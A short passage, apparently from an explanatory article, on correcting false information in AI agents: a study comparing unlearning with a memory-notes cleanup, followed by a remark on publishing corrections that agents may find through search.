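Unlearning doesn't clean up the agent's notes either. When Zhao and colleagues used LUNE alone, 83.4% of the agent's later actions still relied on invalid information because the old notes remained in memory. Cleaning up only the notes reduced that to zero, but the model's weights still suppressed just 12.5% of what they should have. Doing both solved the first problem and most of the second.

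A developer who can't afford retraining or unlearning can publish a correction and hope the agent finds it, as chatbots seem to have found the news about bixonimania. The correction helps only when the agent runs a search, and a small invented company may never attract that kind of news coverage.
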